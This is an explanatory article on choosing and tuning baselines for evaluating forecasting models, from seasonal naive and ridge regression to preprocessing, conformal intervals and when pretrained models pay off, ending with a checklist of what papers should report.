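For intermittent series, which are mostly zeros, a forecast of zero is a useful extra baseline. Absolute error alone can mislead on such series. In *SpikeProphecy*, a given brain cell is inactive in most of the 50-millisecond intervals. The last-value forecast had a mean absolute error of 0.260, lower than all seven deep networks (0.283 to 0.301), but essentially no correlation with the actual activity. A tester should add squared error or another measure that rewards forecasting the rare events.

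When values are missing, the seasonal naive forecast should copy by timestamp instead of by position. If the value at 6 p.m. yesterday is missing, the forecast can use the value from 6 p.m. the day before. Joining the two ends of the gap can shift the cycle, so the forecast for 6 p.m. copies a value from another hour. Daylight saving time causes a similar one-hour shift twice a year.

In *When Do Foundation Models Pay Off?*, Jerome and Simon (2026) removed long constant stretches from an hourly ride-sharing series because these would have made the denominator of MASE zero. This left 329 of 541 values. The 212 deleted hours are not a whole number of days, so at least one join must have shifted the daily cycle. Marking the stretches as missing would have kept the cycle aligned.

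### Fitting the ridge model

The ridge model has more settings, but a small search covers them:

1. Subtract the mean of the 2021–2022 demand and divide by its standard deviation. Using 2024 data here would give the model information about the test year's level.
2. Try context lengths L of 168, 336, 504 and 672 hours. These are whole weeks, so each context contains the same hour on the same weekday. Huang and colleagues found that the best length varies a lot between series, so it is safer to test several.
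3. For each L, try penalties λ from 0.1 to 1,000,000, each ten times the last. That makes 32 fits, which take seconds to minutes on an ordinary computer.
4. Forecast every day of 2023 with each fit, and keep the combination with the lowest error. The error measure should be the one for the final test.
5. If the best λ or L is at the end of its range, extend the range and repeat.
6. Fit the chosen model again on all the data from 2021 to 2023, then forecast 2024.

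In the last step, λ can stay the same if the software minimises the total squared error, as in the earlier formula. If it minimises the average squared error, λ should be about a third smaller.

If the dataset covers several states, the choice between separate weights for each state and shared weights is another setting to test on 2023. With shared weights, each state's demand must first be standardized using its own mean and standard deviation, or the largest state will dominate the fit.

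The tester also has to decide whether and how often to refit the linear model during 2024. Refitting every month lets it learn from recent data, as a company would, but it is then trained on newer data than a pretrained model. Either choice is acceptable if the paper states it. Toner and colleagues, for example, refitted every 200 steps.

*What Does History Add?* (2026) follows most of this procedure for 17 ridge models. It standardises with training data only, leaves the constant unpenalised and uses validation data to choose each model's penalty from six values between 0.01 and 1,000. The models predict the change from the current value, so a heavy penalty moves their forecasts towards the current value plus an average change.

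### What a bad penalty does

In the *SpikeProphecy* test described earlier, the linear model had more inputs than training examples, and its penalty λ was fixed at only 0.0001. Its forecasts had a correlation of −0.015 with new data. Choosing λ for each recording session from 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 raised the correlation to +0.023. The deep networks still scored far higher, so the small penalty explains the negative score but very little of the gap between the linear model and the networks.

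The tuned result has two flaws. *SpikeProphecy* chose λ on the same data it used for scoring, which makes the +0.023 slightly too high. In 32 of the 39 sessions, the chosen λ was also the largest one tested, so a larger one might have done better. The improvement would probably have been small, because the forecasts approach a constant as λ grows, and a constant forecast has no correlation with the data.

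The model's mean absolute error of 0.813 after tuning points to a separate problem, because forecasting each cell's average gave an error of only 0.350. A ridge model with a heavy penalty should produce nearly that average, but the code passed the output through a function that keeps forecasts positive, which added roughly 0.5 to 0.7 to each one.

Setting λ to a very large value and checking that the forecasts equal the training average would catch such an error. If the model shrinks towards the seasonal naive forecast instead, its forecasts should match that one, plus a constant if the model has one.

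### Giving each method the same information

A baseline that uses only the context tests something different from one fitted to years of history. If a zero-shot model beats the seasonal naive forecast and a small autoregression fitted to the same 504 hours of context, it has gained something from pretraining that these simple methods can't extract from the context.

The grid operator has the demand history, so it can compare a zero-shot model with the ridge model fitted to 2021–2023 to decide which to use. A pretrained model could beat the context-only baselines and still lose to the ridge model, which would make it a good choice for a new series but not for Victoria's demand. A fine-tuned model has also learned from the history, so the ridge model is the natural baseline for it.

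A fair comparison also has to account for extra inputs. In the university building test, TimesFM also received covariates, which are related series such as temperature, while the weekly copy used only past demand. The 43% gain therefore reflects both the model and the extra data. A ridge regression with the same inputs would help separate the two effects.

### The same choice of preprocessing

Galindo Padilha, de Mattos Neto and Cruz (2026), in *Are We Really Benchmarking Forecasting Models?*, tested how much preprocessing affects a comparison. They ran 11 models with 16 combinations of four steps on about 29,000 series from the M4 competition. The steps were scaling, a transformation that evens out the variance, first differencing and seasonal differencing. First differencing replaces each value with its change from the previous one, and seasonal differencing uses the change from one cycle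 earlier. The table shows the average MASE of four of the models:

| Preprocessing | Linear regression | ARIMA | PatchTST | Chronos-2 (trained on artificial series) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.87 | 2.35 | 2.77 | 2.29 |
| Scaling | 2.87 | 2.30 | 2.66 | 2.29 |
| First differences | 2.27 | 2.23 | 3.16 | 2.09 |
| First and seasonal differences | 3.13 | 2.44 | 6.53 | 3.28 |

On the raw data, linear regression was worse than PatchTST. Using first differences cut linear regression's error by 21%, to below PatchTST's lowest error in any of the 16 combinations (2.48). Chronos-2's lead over linear regression shrank from 20% on the raw data to 8% when both used first differences.

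PatchTST and Chronos-2 adjust for the level of each context internally, while plain linear regression doesn't. Many benchmarks preprocess the data only by scaling it, which made no difference to linear regression here.

Extra preprocessing can make forecasts worse. Needless differencing adds noise, and reversing the variance transformation can then magnify the errors. With that transformation and both kinds of differencing, linear regression's average MASE was about 10³⁷.

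Galindo Padilha and colleagues also report that choosing the best of the 16 combinations for each series reduced the models' errors by 27% to 87%. These gains are an upper limit, because a forecaster can't know in advance which combination will work best. Picking the best of 16 also favours models whose results vary a lot. The MLP, a simple neural network, rose from tenth to first by average rank, while linear regression fell from sixth to last.

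The fairest rule is to offer every method the same preprocessing options and choose among them using validation data. For the ridge model, the options could include subtracting the last value of each context, subtracting its mean, or neither. The linear models in this study were also limited on hourly series, where they received only the last 24 values and so could not use the value from the same hour a week earlier.

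### Adding a range to a naive forecast

When the score covers a range of outcomes, the baseline needs a range too. Manokhin (2026), in *Report the Floor*, proposes a simple one called the conformal last-value interval. It is centred on the last value, and its width comes from past changes:

1. Calculate the absolute change |y(t) − y(t−1)| at every past step, which gives n numbers.
2. Sort them from smallest to largest.
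3. For an interval that should contain 80% of outcomes, take the number in position 0.8(n + 1), rounded up.
4. Add it to the last value and subtract it from the last value.

For the small series 10, 20, 30, 20, 12, 22, 30, 18, the sizes of the changes, in order, are 8, 8, 10, 10, 10, 10, 12. The position is 6.4, which rounds up to 7, and the seventh size is 12, so the interval is 18 ± 12. A 95% interval needs at least 19 past changes, because with fewer the position is beyond the end of the list.

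Manokhin compared this last-value interval with 19 other methods, none of them a pretrained forecaster, on one-step-ahead forecasts of 2,217 real series. He used the Winkler score, which adds a large penalty to the interval's width when the outcome falls outside it. The last-value interval beat Conformal Seasonal Pools, an earlier method of his, on 71% of the series and quantile regression on 48%. Methods that adjust to changing conditions or combine several models usually did better than the last-value interval. The strongest, SPCI, beat it on 76% of the series. The last-value method's nominal 95% intervals contained 91% of the outcomes, at least as many as any competitor's.

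The interval works much less well at longer horizons, because its width stays the same while the last value becomes out of date. On six datasets with horizons of 24 or 30 steps, it ranked last of eight methods, and its 95% intervals contained only 76% of the outcomes. A seasonal version, which uses the seasonal naive forecast and the past changes over one cycle, contained 85%. DeepNPTS, the only trained neural network in that test, contained 66%.

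Widening the interval by a fixed formula can make it too wide. In *Forecasting Daily Household Electricity Demand in a Hot-Arid City*, the last-value forecast's intervals widened as they would for a random walk. Its probabilistic score was 0.999 times the seasonal naive forecast's at the shortest horizon but 1.424 times at the longest, although its central forecast remained just as accurate.

Manokhin suggests choosing between the last-value and seasonal intervals separately for each step ahead, based on which forecast had the smaller median error in the past. On hourly data, the seasonal interval became the better choice after two or three hours, so it would apply to most of the day in Victoria's day-ahead forecasts. The ridge model's interval can be based on its errors at each hour ahead on the 2023 data, not on the training data.

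### When is a pretrained model worth the cost?

Jerome and Simon measured what they call the break-even point, the amount of training data a classical method needs to match the best zero-shot forecaster. They tested six versions of Chronos-Bolt, Moirai and Lag-Llama against seasonal naive, exponential smoothing (ETS), ARIMA and XGBoost, a method based on decision trees. They trained the classical methods on 2% to 100% of the available data, but let all the models use the full history before each forecast as context, up to their own limits.

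On 16 of 30 datasets, the best pretrained model beat the classical methods at every training size. On six others, a classical method needed at most 5% of the training data to catch up, and on the remaining eight it needed 20% or more. With all the training data, ARIMA was the best classical method on 11 datasets, seasonal naive on seven, and ETS and XGBoost on six each. On most datasets, a single classical baseline would therefore have understated how well classical methods can do.

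The break-even point has little meaning for the seasonal naive forecast, which doesn't train. On exchange rates, solar power, weather and monthly tourism, its error was 7% to 19% lower than that of the best pretrained model, and it was the better choice as soon as one full cycle was available to copy.

Other choices probably helped the pretrained models. Jerome and Simon fitted ARIMA and ETS to at most 200 values and limited the seasonal cycle to 24 steps. On 15-minute data, 24 steps cover only six hours, so neither method could represent a daily cycle. They acknowledge that they didn't tune the classical methods. Each result also comes from at most five test forecasts per dataset, so the category of any one dataset is uncertain.

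They recommend starting with a zero-shot model if a seasonal series has fewer than 700 training values, and checking the classical methods again as data accumulate. For other series, they suggest a short trial, because the length, noise and seasonality of a series did not predict which kind of model would do better. They also advise against fine-tuning on short series. Even with all the training data, fine-tuning with LoRA, the usual lightweight method, gave an error more than 5% below the best zero-shot error on three datasets and more than 5% above it on 11.

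Computing time was a small part of the burden. All the runs with pretrained models, including fine-tuning, took about four hours on one graphics processor, and the classical methods took about an hour on ordinary processors. Hyndman advises organisations to also consider response times, hosting, dependence on a vendor and the difficulty of explaining the forecasts. He recommends trusting a rolling evaluation on their own data over any public leaderboard.

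### Does tuning stop a baseline from being simple?

A seasonal naive forecast is useful partly because it needs no tuning. A ridge model chosen from hundreds of combinations of settings is arguably no longer a quick and simple reference, and a large enough search can also overfit the validation data.

*WhatIf-Bench* gives an idea of what light tuning can do. This benchmark asks models to forecast a series after changes in its covariates. Its plain ridge regression used only the covariates at the step it was forecasting, with a fixed penalty, and had a skill score of 25.4% against the last-value forecast. In an additional experiment, the researchers behind *WhatIf-Bench* tried 34 variants of ridge regression, linear regression and XGBoost, and reported the best of each on the test data:

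| Model | Plain | Best variant |
|---|---|---|
| Ridge regression | 25.4% | 32.7% |
| Linear regression | 26.2% | 32.9% |
| XGBoost | 42.9% | 51.6% |

The paper does not treat the tuned versions as valid baselines, because tuning on the test data inflates their results. This bias strengthens the main conclusion, because even with the advantage, the regression models stayed well behind the best pretrained model, which scored 64.5%. They also still did much worse when covariates took values outside their past range.

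Plain XGBoost did worse than all seven pretrained models, but tuned XGBoost did slightly better than three of them, including Chronos-2.

Adding the latest value of the series as an input raised ridge regression's skill score from 25.4% to 30.5%, about 70% of its total improvement. Leaving out such a basic input was an obvious omission, and adding it doesn't make the baseline heavily tuned.

How much to tune the ridge model depends on the claim. If researchers claim that a network has learned something no linear model can capture, they should compare it with the best linear model they can find, however long the search takes, because the result is still a single matrix of weights. If they claim that a pretrained model saves effort, that effort includes tuning the ridge model, so they should report the tuning time and include an untuned version. In both cases, they should fix the list of settings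 before looking at the test data and give the neural models a comparable search.

### What should a paper report?

- The dates and number of the test forecasts, and how the paper handles any that failed.
- The value of m and how the researchers chose it, with errors in the original units for the last-value forecast and for each cycle they tried.
- For ridge regression, the values of L and λ, the ranges searched, the scaling of the data, whether the penalty applies to the total or average error, whether channels share weights, and the refit schedule.
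- The history, context and extra inputs that each method received.
- The preprocessing for each method and the data used to choose it.
- Separate scores for the central forecast and the range, with the share of outcomes that fell inside the range.
- The uncertainty of the differences between methods, from resampling or a rank test.
- The number of settings tried for each method, and the total computing time, including the search.
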